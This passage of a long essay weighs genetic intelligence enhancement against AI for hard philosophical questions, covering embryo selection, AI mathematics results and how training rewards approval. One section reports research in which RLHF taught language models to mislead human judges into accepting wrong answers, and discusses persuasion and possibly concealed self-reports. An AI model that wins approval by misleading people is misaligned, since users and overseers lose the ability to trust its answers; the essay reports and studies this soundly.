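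Dai suspects that academic culture is part of the problem. He has complained that philosophers rarely attack their own ideas in a sustained way or say that a problem has turned out harder than they thought. Academic philosophers replied that this happens more often than outsiders see. Hilary Putnam was famous for changing his mind, and Wesley Salmon gave up an influential theory of causal explanation after others found counterexamples. But one of the philosophers in the discussion conceded that nobody wants to publish a paper that only retracts an earlier claim. Enhanced philosophers who wanted jobs in the same departments would face the same incentives.

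### Why so few clever people work on AI risk

Dai still thinks that increasing human intelligence should have been the first choice, but he raises a serious doubt in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Assuming that his own IQ is 145, he estimated that about 11 million people were smarter than he was. Almost none of them were trying to do anything about the danger from AI, and neither was Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians. Ten years earlier, they might never have thought about it, but Dai says that no longer explains their inaction. He concludes that strategic competence, the ability to see what matters and plan accordingly, seems to have surprisingly little to do with intelligence. He also notes that it took a long time for anyone to write down some very obvious strategic arguments. If he is right, enhancement wouldn't do much for humanity's worst weakness, and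 clever people might create new strategic problems faster than anyone could handle them.

Dai got the figure of 11 million from a chatbot, and it was too high. Another participant pointed out that it assumed a worldwide average IQ of 100, although test-makers set that average using people in rich, healthy countries. When Dai asked the chatbot to try again, it gave 1 million under one assumption and 7.5 million under another. National IQ data are unreliable, so there may be no good answer.

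The exact number doesn't matter much, because Dai's argument has a bigger problem. Even if almost nobody in a large group works on AI risk, the group can still supply far more than its share of the people who do. To use made-up figures, if 2,000 people worldwide worked on AI risk and 500 of them belonged to a group of 5 million with IQs above 145, only one in 10,000 of that group would do the work. The rate among everyone else would be about one in 5 million, so the cleverest people would be over 500 times as likely to do it. That might only be because research jobs go to clever people, rather than because clever people see the danger better. Some clever people who don't work on AI risk may also have considered it and concluded that it is small or that somebody else is better placed to work on it.

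Dai's observation does show that high intelligence is nowhere near enough by itself. If only one in 10,000 people with IQs above 145 takes up a problem that Dai thinks could kill everyone, a society can't rely on enhanced people to take it up unprompted.

### Dai's attempt to explain his own judgement

Dai had considered the same issue in *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge* (2025), where he wondered why he had so often picked out important ideas that others ignored for years. He published one of the first designs for a digital currency in 1998, ten years before Bitcoin's, and was early to argue for pausing AI. Yet he doesn't consider himself exceptionally clever. His SAT score corresponded to an IQ of about 135, although he suspects that this is too low, and he remembers cryptography as full of people much smarter than he was.

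He considers luck, and even the possibility that he is living in a simulation, but favours the explanation that he combined fairly high intelligence and broad knowledge with an absence of two common distortions. One is overconfidence, which cryptography had trained out of him because other people would find flaws in his designs that he couldn't deny. The other is pressure from employers and colleagues, which he escaped by making enough money to stop working in his late twenties.

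In the comments, Dai gives an example from his work on decision theory. An early version of his theory implied that someone playing the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of themselves should cooperate. (In that game, each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.) The standard view was that betrayal is rational, so Dai added complications to make his theory recommend it. He removed them only after Yudkowsky suggested that cooperating could be rational. More intelligence might have let him design better complications, but he needed to question the standard view.

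Dai infers that such distortions may delay important ideas by years or decades, and that even people with much higher IQs may not overcome them. Genetic enhancement might therefore not be enough without separate efforts to reduce them. His argument relies on one man's account of his own success, and some of the positions he counts as successes, such as the importance of metaphilosophy, still have few supporters. Many other independent thinkers may have been just as sceptical of themselves and backed ideas that nobody remembers. Still, Stanovich's finding that clever students show about as much myside bias as others fits Dai's suspicion that a higher IQ wouldn't remove such distortions by itself.

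One commenter suspected that Dai's style of thinking eventually stops being productive, even by its own standards, and suggested that theorists who can't see how to make progress should return to practical problems. Probability theory, for example, grew out of gambling and became very important to philosophers. If philosophy advances this way, better contact with other fields may help it more than higher IQs would.

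### How far IQ can stand in for other traits

Benson-Tilsen replies that a high IQ can partly make up for a lack of other abilities. He imagines one therapist with an IQ of 130 and a great gift for empathy, and another with an IQ of 155 and less of that gift. The second might help clients just as much by thinking of more explanations, correcting wrong ones faster and explaining things more clearly. In the discussion of his later essay, he adds that a high IQ makes up poorly for a lack of rare abilities, such as strategic competence and solving deep philosophical problems. Someone who lacked them would have to be very clever, work very hard and have learned the right ideas from other people.

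How much this matters depends on how the traits combine. If intelligence and self-criticism multiply each other, raising either one helps everybody who has some of both. But if they are separate stages of the work, the slower stage soon limits the overall speed. If a philosopher spends half their time producing arguments and half finding flaws in them, and enhancement makes the first half ten times faster, the whole job still takes 55% as long, so the philosopher works less than twice as fast. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists this as a reason enhancement might do less for AI safety than for AI itself, since safety research draws more on wisdom, patience and humility, which Benson-Tilsen thinks have less to do with IQ.

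He also argues that if there were many more very intelligent people, more people would be both very intelligent and unusually wise. Say that one person in 1,000 has the necessary judgement, regardless of IQ. Among 250,000 people with IQs above 160, 250 would have it, and among 10 million, 10,000 would. That would help philosophical discovery if the best few people can find an answer and convince the others. But the other 9.99 million wouldn't have that judgement, and their choices would matter too, particularly if they could build a superintelligence but not a safe one.

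Benson-Tilsen would like to select for wisdom directly, but wisdom is harder to measure than IQ, and geneticists can't select for a trait they can't measure. He accepts that this makes research on measuring personality more urgent than further research on measuring IQ. He still expects raising IQ alone would be very good on balance, though he calls that belief unstable. That seems fair, given how little anyone knows about people with IQs far above 160.

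### What is left to do if there are no moral facts

Moral anti-realists deny that any moral claim is true independently of what people think or care about. One participant in the discussion of philosophers' methods said that ethics is ultimately a matter of preference, and that the rest is game theory and science, including the science of human preferences. On this view, philosophers haven't found the correct theory of population ethics because there isn't one, so being more intelligent wouldn't help them find it.

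They could still predict the consequences of a policy more accurately, design better compromises between people who want different things, and show people that their values conflict. Derek Parfit found a famous conflict of this kind. One version starts with a billion people who each have a welfare of 100, then adds another billion with a welfare of 10. Many people think this can't make things worse, because the first billion lose nothing and the newcomers have lives worth living. If all 2 billion then have a welfare of 60 instead, total welfare rises from 110 billion to 120 billion and everyone is equal, which looks like an improvement. It seems to follow that 2 billion people at 60 are no worse than a billion at 100. Repeating these steps leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, which most people think is much worse than the starting point.

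It took a very good philosopher to notice this, and smarter ones would presumably notice more. But someone still has to decide which judgement to give up. Realists think at least one of the judgements is false, and that a smarter philosopher might be able to tell which. Anti-realists think people have to consider which one they care about least, and that being smarter doesn't make one person's answer more correct than another's.

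Whether there are moral facts also affects who should become smarter. If there are, an enhanced philosopher is better able to discover them, and everyone has reason to consider the philosopher's conclusions. If there aren't, those conclusions matter to other people only to the extent that they started out with values similar to the philosopher's. An anti-realist therefore has a good reason to want to be smarter, but less reason to want a new generation of smarter strangers, which is all embryo selection can provide.

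Other hard questions remain even if moral anti-realism is true. A particular digit of π is even or odd whatever anyone prefers, and it seems that an emulated brain either feels pain or doesn't, even if how much we care is up to us. Philosophers called illusionists deny that consciousness as people usually conceive of it exists. If they are right, deciding which machines count as conscious may also be partly a choice.

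Whether enhanced philosophers agree might be evidence about which questions have answers. If people from very different cultures became much smarter and kept arriving at the same theory of population ethics, anti-realists would need to explain why. Agreement within one small group would be weaker evidence. Benson-Tilsen lists the possibility that the first enhanced people would form a close community, make the same mistakes and be slow to correct one another. If enhanced philosophers kept disagreeing, the anti-realists might be right, or the philosophers might still not be clever enough.

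## Can AI be trusted where answers cannot be checked?

Artificial philosophers might disagree as much as enhanced human ones, and the way AI is trained adds another problem. Developers shape what a model says by rewarding some answers more than others. In mathematics and programming, they can often reward an answer for being right. In philosophy nobody can do that directly, so developers have to reward something else, such as whether people like the answer.

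### What training rewards

To make a model better at algebra, a developer has it attempt each problem many times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. If 5 of 100 attempts are right, training makes the model more likely to do what it did in those 5 and less likely to do what it did in the other 95. The program checks only the final answer, so training doesn't reward a confident tone.

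A proof has no final answer to compare, but a program can still check it if somebody writes it in a formal language. In 2022, Polu, Han and Sutskever described an early OpenAI system that used such a checker. Their model searched for proofs, the checker rejected the faulty ones, and the model trained on the rest before trying harder problems.

Even in mathematics, a training reward is only as reliable as the check on the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a log kept by a research group that tests AI models, records that several models had correctly answered a problem that Epoch had misstated. Training on the faulty version would have penalized them for reasoning correctly.

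In philosophy, the usual substitute for checking answers is human approval. A model writes two answers to a question, and people choose the one they think is better. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first to give answers that the second scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that judges approve of 80% of a model's sound arguments and 40% of its unsound ones. If half of its arguments are sound, it wins approval 60% of the time. It could raise that to 70% by making three quarters of its arguments sound, or by making as many mistakes as before but presenting them well enough that judges approve of 60% of the unsound arguments. Both changes earn the same reward, so training will tend to produce whichever is easier to learn.

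Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found the second kind of improvement in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a long passage, and its attempts at programming problems. RLHF didn't make the model better at either task, but the share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% for the passages and from 30% to 48% for the programs. The judges were rushed and the models are now old. Still, the researchers could detect the problem only because they knew the right answers, and nobody knows the right answers in population ethics.

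Philosophers would probably be harder to fool, but training could still teach a model to exploit their weaknesses. Schwitzgebel and Cushman showed that the order in which philosophers read two trolley cases affects their verdicts. If a model got more approval for presenting the cases in a particular order, it would learn to use that order, even if its developers had never thought of it.

Developers could instead ask several models and trust the answers they share. If five models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a unanimous answer is right about 88% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes because they learned from the same books, it is right only 60% of the time. Developers can measure how independent the mistakes are in geometry, where they can check the answers, but models that err independently there might still share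 a bias about morality. Rewarding models for agreeing would make shared bias worse, because each model would do best by predicting what the others will find convincing.

Coherence is easier to measure, and AI models already do well on it in at least one debate about science. But there are usually several ways to make a set of beliefs coherent. For example, someone might believe that dogs feel pain, that a mechanical dog wouldn't, and that behaviour alone determines whether something feels pain. If the mechanical dog behaves exactly like a real one, they have to give up one of these beliefs. An AI rewarded for coherence would do just as well by deciding that dogs feel nothing as by giving up either of the other two beliefs. Rewarding coherence can also favour persuasion, because readers have trouble objecting to a set of beliefs with no visible contradictions.

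On the escalating ladder, each generation of models would grade the next. On a Forethought podcast, Fin Moorhouse was sceptical that repeated self-evaluation would work well enough.

### What AI can do in mathematics

Mathematics shows how quickly AI can improve when people can check the answers. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the original 48 Tier 4 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

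The scores aren't perfectly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that the June 2026 corrections addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 has only 43 problems. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. That access doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those that Epoch had held back. The rise is still much too large for these complications to explain.

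On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 families of related results, most of them produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results have proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

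OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts related to his field. Only seven struck him as relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about the proofs that Lean hasn't checked.

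In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who couldn't make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. When she asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, its reply described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". Two OpenAI models had given conflicting answers about the same mathematics. Mathematicians can try to write the proof in Lean and run it, rather than judge which answer sounds more convincing. They couldn't do this if the models gave conflicting answers about population ethics.

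But people still have to check that the Lean version proves what they think it does. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, both as a written proof and in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the two. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports that the Lean code often puts stronger conditions on the derivatives of certain functions than the written proof does, so the code can't guarantee that the written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a genuine solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

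Lean is useful even so, because it leaves people with less to check. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results in August. It is 249 pages long, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A reader who trusts Lean can skip most of those pages and check only that the formal statements match what mathematicians meant by the original questions. Without a formal proof, experts have to do the checking. In October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which is central to particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page proof private because they first wanted to be convinced it was correct.

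### What a proof leaves open

An AI could prove every provable theorem and still not answer the philosophical questions about mathematics. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a set of axioms, but not that the axioms are true. For example, the continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute it, if those axioms are consistent. Some philosophers think it is true or false anyway, and that we should look for better axioms to settle it. Others think that several kinds of set theory are equally good and that there is nothing further to discover.

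An AI's handling of logical uncertainty is slightly easier to test. A better theorem prover settles more claims, but someone still has to decide what probability to give the rest. An AI could bet on digits of π before a computer works them out, and people could check whether about 70% of the claims it considers 70% likely turn out to be true. This would be real evidence about its judgement, but the test only works for claims that somebody eventually settles, which excludes the hardest cases in AI bargaining.

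### Moral questions

The standard for a correct moral answer depends on what morality is. If there are moral facts, the AI's answer has to match them, and we have no independent way of finding out what they are. If morality depends on what people would want on reflection, the answer is a prediction of what they would want. They could partly test it by reflecting and seeing whether they come to agree, although the AI's arguments might have changed their minds.

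Researchers have mostly studied what people think of an AI's moral reasoning. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues had 900 Americans rate advice from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 50 dilemmas from Appiah's *New York Times* column, The Ethicist. On average, people considered GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. But OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on human approval, so we should expect people to approve of its advice whether or not it is good.

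In *MoReBench*, Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues (2025) used criteria set by philosophers to grade models' reasoning rather than their verdicts. The test has 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria for what good reasoning about them should include or avoid. A criterion might be that the model notices a particular person's interests, which is much easier to check than whether its conclusion is right. However, a model could meet every criterion and still be wrong, especially if the philosophers share a blind spot.

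An older experiment shows why it is risky to judge philosophy by how it reads. In 2023, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser reported that they had trained GPT-3 on Daniel Dennett's works, then asked both the model and Dennett ten questions. For each question, participants had to pick out Dennett's answer from among four by the model. The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. On two questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than his. GPT-3 was far weaker than today's models and could hardly have shared Dennett's understanding of the mind, but the experts often mistook its answers for his.

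Philosophers may also become less independent judges of AI. In Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026), the philosopher Dan Kaufman says a number of his colleagues are embracing AI in their research. If philosophers learn from AI models what a good argument looks like, their approval of the models' arguments becomes weaker evidence that those arguments are good.

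### What an AI's word about its own mind is worth

People usually take each other's word for what they feel, but there is less reason to take an AI's word on whether it is conscious. The AI learned to talk from people, who constantly describe their feelings, and its developers then decided how it should discuss the subject. It will deny being conscious if they reward it for doing so, whether or not it is, and it may claim to have feelings in either case if they reward emotional warmth. An answer that would be the same either way is not evidence of whether the AI is conscious.

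The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed keeping an AI away from everything people have said about consciousness and seeing whether it comes up with the idea by itself. That would be better evidence, but the test doesn't work on today's language models, because they learned from human writing that is full of the idea.

Researchers can compare some of a model's self-reports with what is happening inside it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into Claude models and asked whether they noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, noticed the pattern and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. This suggests that models' statements about themselves sometimes depend on their internal states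 and don't only repeat what people write. But a machine might be able to detect its own states without feeling anything.

Cameron Berg and colleagues (2025) found that models were more likely to claim conscious experience when the researchers suppressed internal features associated with deception and role-play. The models may represent themselves as conscious and have learned to hide it. Suppressing those features may instead make a model talk more like the people whose writing it learned from, who are conscious. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is correct.

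Even a perfectly honest AI could be wrong. If Searle and Block are right, a machine might sincerely report pain and yet feel nothing.

### Will philosophy lag behind?

If training works best where people can check the answers, philosophical competence may lag behind other abilities. Dai has worried about this for years. In an interview for Forethought, he and Moorhouse discussed whether the wisdom of the leading AIs will inevitably fall dangerously far behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

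Dai explains his reasons in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, an essay from early 2024. AI image generators could then produce beautiful landscapes, but they often drew hands with four or six fingers. He lists several possible explanations, including that clear pictures of hands were scarce and that hands made up only a small part of the training data. Philosophy has similar problems, because good examples are scarce and a lot of text labelled "philosophy" is unhelpful. But people can recognise a bad hand immediately, they understand how hands work, and they can take more photographs. None of this applies to philosophy, so Dai sees less reason to expect its problems to go away.

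One commenter suggested that the landscapes were just as bad as the hands, and that people are simply better at noticing mistakes in hands. Dai replied that a human artist who could paint such landscapes would never draw the wrong number of fingers. If the commenter was right, the analogy is more worrying, because bad philosophy, like a bad landscape, might look fine to almost everyone. Dai later reported that AI had become much better at drawing hands, but when he showed four leading models of 2025 a picture of hands with eight fingers, three counted ten and the other counted twelve.

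Another commenter asked why AIs wouldn't become competent at philosophy by default, through general skills that transfer from other subjects, the existing philosophical literature and human feedback. The commenter also expected people to notice if AIs were bad at philosophy and refuse to give them power, just as nobody would employ AI mathematicians who were bad at mathematics. The commenter thought that AI philosophy that only looks good was a special case of a general problem, since an AI could also recommend economic policies that look good but aren't.

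Dai answered that people can probably recover from bad economic policies but might use new technology to lock in their current values. He also feared that people wouldn't know how to resist AIs that developers had optimised for persuasion. He was uncertain about many of the commenter's questions, but thought the uncertainty itself left a lot of room for risk. The commenter's weakest claim is that people would notice incompetent philosophy. People notice bad mathematics because they can check it, but in philosophy they may notice only the mistakes that are still visible after training.

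The claim about transfer is stronger. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, and that it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. If he is right, we might expect an AI that is good at the other sciences to be good at philosophy too. In a forum discussion of this view, one participant objected that feedback matters, not whether philosophy is called a science. An AI that decided that 2 + 2 = 5 would soon fail at its work, while one that adopted a terrible ideology might still do its work very well.

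Mathematics provides some evidence that AI's abilities can transfer to answers that are harder to check. In June 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao said that "you can't hire enough humans to grade" the long proofs that AI would need to practise on. A month later, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three former medallists graded its written proofs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, OpenAI said this was a general reasoning model that it hadn't trained specifically for the Olympiad. The model therefore seems to have applied abilities it learned elsewhere. But the graders could still agree on what counted as a proof.

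In *MoReBench*, however, Chiu and colleagues found that models' results on mathematics, coding and science tests didn't predict how well they did at moral reasoning. This is only one test, and its criteria might measure a style of writing that some capable models don't use.

AI may be more trustworthy in some parts of philosophy than in others. Finding a hidden contradiction or a counterexample is a lot like mathematics, so AI will probably become very good at it. Deciding which of several conflicting beliefs to give up is much less like mathematics, and philosophers have made little progress on it. AI might therefore produce far more objections and positions without helping anyone choose between them. We would also have trouble measuring how far AI lags in philosophy. Tier 4 scores rose from 13% to almost 98% in about a year, but nobody can track correct answers in moral philosophy the same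 way.

### Would enhanced people be easier to check?

Nobody could check an enhanced philosopher's theory of population ethics against a known answer either, and smarter people might give longer and subtler arguments that fewer people could follow.

Intelligence alone doesn't always settle disputes, even among outstanding mathematicians. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki published about 500 pages that he said proved the abc conjecture, an important claim in number theory. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix visited him in 2018 and concluded that the proof had a serious gap. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood it, and he hasn't withdrawn it, although most specialists don't accept it. A complete proof in Lean, which a computer can check, could settle the dispute no matter who wrote it, but an enhanced philosopher couldn't offer anything similar.

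Enhanced people have an advantage over AI on the question of consciousness. We would have good reason to believe an enhanced person who reports pain, because their brain is much like everyone else's and nobody has adjusted it millions of times to produce the reports a company prefers. But that isn't a reason to believe their theory of machine consciousness, since they can't feel what a machine feels either.

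Enhanced philosophers have a smaller advantage over AIs on moral questions. They too would have learned from approval, in their case from their teachers, and this would push them towards what other philosophers find convincing, though much less strongly than RLHF pushes AIs. AIs are also easier to test for some errors, because researchers can show fresh copies of a model the trolley cases in either order, while a person who has answered once remembers the question.

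Human enhancement might make it easier for people to trust work they can't check themselves. One forum participant said they couldn't follow Alexander Grothendieck's algebraic geometry but trusted it because people who could follow it said it was correct. If society enhanced people gradually, there would be people at every level of ability, and each group could check the work of the group slightly above it. A sudden jump to superintelligence would leave nobody in between, although developers could keep a series of weaker models for the same purpose. Both approaches require the people or models at each level to agree about what counts as good work. Philosophers often lack the agreement that algebraic geometers mostly have, so in philosophy the checking might fail at the first step.

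## How much enhancement is possible, and how soon

A society with people at every level of ability, each group checking the one above, would need a way to raise intelligence well beyond the present human range. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* lists the main candidates. Parents could choose among embryos, biologists could select or edit cells before an embryo exists, surgeons could alter or wire up adult brains, and engineers could copy a brain into a computer. Parents can already buy embryo selection, but the gain is small. Each method that might raise intelligence much more depends on at least one step that nobody has managed in people.

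### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, and someone must choose which to transfer to the womb first. A company can read each embryo's DNA from a few cells and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Parents who want a clever child can then pick the embryo with the highest score for IQ.

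How much this helps depends partly on r, the correlation between the score and IQ, which is 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. It also depends on n, the number of embryos. The highest of n random draws from a bell curve is on average i(n) standard deviations above the mean, where i(n) is 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. Finally, one couple's embryos are siblings, and siblings have only half the genetic variance of unrelated people. Their scores therefore have a smaller standard deviation, by a factor of √2. Putting these together:

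Expected gain in IQ points ≈ 15 × r × i(n) / √2

Suppose a polygenic score explains 10% of the variance in IQ, a correlation of about 0.32. The highest-scoring of ten embryos should then gain about 5 points over a random one. Choosing from twenty embryos would give about 6 points, and choosing from a thousand only about 11. Doubling the variance explained to 20% would help more than doubling the number of embryos, raising the gain from ten embryos to about 7 points.

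Published estimates vary a lot, mostly because they assume different polygenic scores. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, considered an ideal score that captured all the genetic effects that simply add up. The independent writer Gwern, in *Embryo selection*, calculated both a ceiling for scores based on common variants and the gain from the best score of 2016. The geneticist Sasha Gusev, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, used a study that compared siblings to calculate a lower ceiling. Ehud Karavani and colleagues applied the scores available at the time to real and simulated couples, and Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* gives their result for ten embryos.

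| Estimate | Score assumed | Gain from the best of ten embryos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shulman and Bostrom | Ideal, explaining about half of the variance | 11.5 points |
| Gwern's ceiling | Explains 33% of the variance | 9 points |
| Gusev's ceiling | Explains 14% of the variance | 6 points |
| Gwern, with the technology of 2016 | Best available | 3 points |
| Karavani and colleagues | Best available in 2019 | 3 points |

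Karavani's team's *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) reports a gain of about 2.5 IQ points. The formula gives the same figure for five embryos and a score that explains 4% of the variance. Shai Carmi, who led the research, thought bigger gains might be possible in 20 years or so, particularly for IQ, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies*.

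### What the companies can show

Herasight, an American company that sells IQ predictions for embryos, has since reported a better score. Its researchers tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The score's correlation with results on a short reasoning test was 0.41 across families and about 0.36 between siblings, who share a family background.

The test has only 13 questions, so a person who takes it twice may get quite different results. The researchers corrected for that noise, combined the result with one from a sample of American children, and estimated that the score correlates at about 0.45 with underlying ability within families. At that correlation, the best of ten embryos should gain about 7 points and the best of five between 5 and 6.

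This appears to exceed Gusev's ceiling of 14%, mostly because of the correction for test noise. Before that correction, Herasight's score explained about 13% of the variance within families, just under his ceiling. If the tests behind his estimate were as noisy as the British test, the same correction would raise his ceiling to about 23%.

However, outsiders can't fully check the result, because Herasight kept the recipe for its score secret. One of the journal's three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless the company disclosed it. The editor published the paper anyway, but acknowledged that nobody could independently verify how much of the variance the score explains. The researchers did find the same general pattern with a weaker score they built from public data.

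Scores also work best for people whose ancestry is similar to that of the original studies' participants, as *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* explains. The effect of Herasight's score was about two thirds as large among African Americans as among European Americans, and a little under 60% as large among East Asian Americans. A Nigerian or Japanese couple would therefore get less benefit for the same price.

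### What one couple can expect

Even with an average gain of 5 points, results for individual children would vary widely. If ordinary siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, the chosen embryo would turn out less clever than a randomly chosen sibling about one time in three. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* describes a similar result for height, which is much easier to predict than IQ. In families with an average of ten children, the child with the top score grew up to be the tallest in only a quarter of cases.

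Ten healthy embryos is also an optimistic number, as Gusev points out, and many of them won't become babies. Suppose each transferred embryo has an even chance of success, and the clinic transfers them in ranked order, best first, until one succeeds. The expected gain from ten embryos then falls from about 5 points to a little under 4.

Michigan Public's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) reports that screening can cost as much as $50,000 on top of IVF. The companies say they have scored thousands of embryos and helped to create dozens, possibly hundreds, of babies. Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, said that current evidence doesn't support the scores' accuracy, especially for complicated traits like IQ. The companies say they have carefully validated their scores, but they did so on people who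 were already born. It will be years before anybody can test whether the selected children are cleverer than their unselected siblings would have been. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a September 2026 study of breast cancer scores, also concludes that researchers haven't fully tested such scores in embryos, and advises against using them alone in routine care.

Even a small rise in average IQ would produce many more people with very high IQs. Among a million ordinary births, about 30 children would have an IQ above 160. If every child gained 7 points, about 200 would. But a million families would have to go through IVF and screening to produce those 170 extra people. There are much cheaper ways to raise average IQ. A commenter on *New cause area*, a March 2026 post in which Benson-Tilsen asks philanthropists to fund enhancement, claims that removing lead from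 children's surroundings costs less than a dollar per IQ point. Embryo screening at $50,000 for 7 points costs about $7,000 per point. Benson-Tilsen supports removing lead too, but it wouldn't do much to raise the highest level of ability.

### Selecting again and again

Choosing among embryos is limited to the gene combinations two parents happen to produce. Repeated selection would get around this limit by breeding several generations in the laboratory. Biologists would take cells from the best embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and choose again. Only the last generation would grow into children. According to the wiki entry *Iterated embryo selection*, this could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations in a fraction of the time a person takes to grow up.

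Shulman and Bostrom estimate that, with an ideal score, five rounds would add less than 65 points and ten rounds less than 130. Torres's figure of nearly 130 presumably comes from the ten-round estimate. With a score that explains 10% of the variance, five rounds would add at most about 25 points, and probably fewer, because each round uses up some of the variation that the next would select from.

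The missing step is turning ordinary human cells into healthy eggs and sperm. Biologists have done it in mice. In September 2025, researchers at Oregon Health & Science University reported a partial success with human cells. They put the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs, made the nuclei discard about half of their chromosomes, and fertilised the eggs with sperm. Only about 9% of the fertilised eggs developed for around six days, and the resulting embryos had the wrong sets of chromosomes. Repeated selection would have to work reliably over several rounds, each starting from cells that had already been through the process.

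Another option in Benson-Tilsen's overview is to choose whole chromosomes. Each parent has 23 pairs and passes on one chromosome from each, so a child results from 46 choices between two chromosomes. Normally these choices are random, and the chromosomes in each pair mix a little. If biologists could always pick the better chromosome, and all chromosomes mattered equally, the child's polygenic score would be almost four standard deviations above the couple's average. At an r of one third, that comes to about 19 IQ points. A couple choosing among embryos would need tens of millions to find one with such a high score.

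### Editing the genome directly

Editing could give a child genetic variants that neither parent carries. Tools like CRISPR can find a chosen stretch of DNA and change it. But intelligence depends on thousands of variants, nearly all of them with tiny effects. The largest effect that Gwern's *Embryo editing* takes from a 2015 study is about half an IQ point. If every edit added that much, a gain of 50 points would take at least 100 edits, and in practice it would take many more.

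Some of those edits would do nothing, because people inherit neighbouring variants together and a study may identify a variant that only sits next to the one that matters. This makes little difference when parents choose among embryos, because an embryo with the identified variant usually has the one that matters as well. Each edit can also damage the DNA or change the wrong part of the genome.

*How to Make Superbabies*, a roadmap for editing many sites at once, argues that this research is full of easy discoveries that established scientists are ignoring. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, which sells embryo tests, is less optimistic. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, he says that editing many sites "may be quite a few years away", though he has a commercial reason to prefer selecting embryos over editing them.

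Benson-Tilsen thinks that producing a cell with the desired genome is probably not very hard, and that the main bottleneck is then getting the right chemical marks on the cell's DNA, which determine which genes are active. Eggs and sperm normally reset these marks before a new embryo starts to develop. A cell that has spent months being edited and selected in a dish may have the wrong marks, and then even an excellent genome may not produce a healthy baby. Cloning illustrates the problem. Dolly the sheep had a good genome, copied from an adult, but she was the only lamb from 277 attempts, a failure rate that nobody could responsibly risk with children.

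### What seven standard deviations would take

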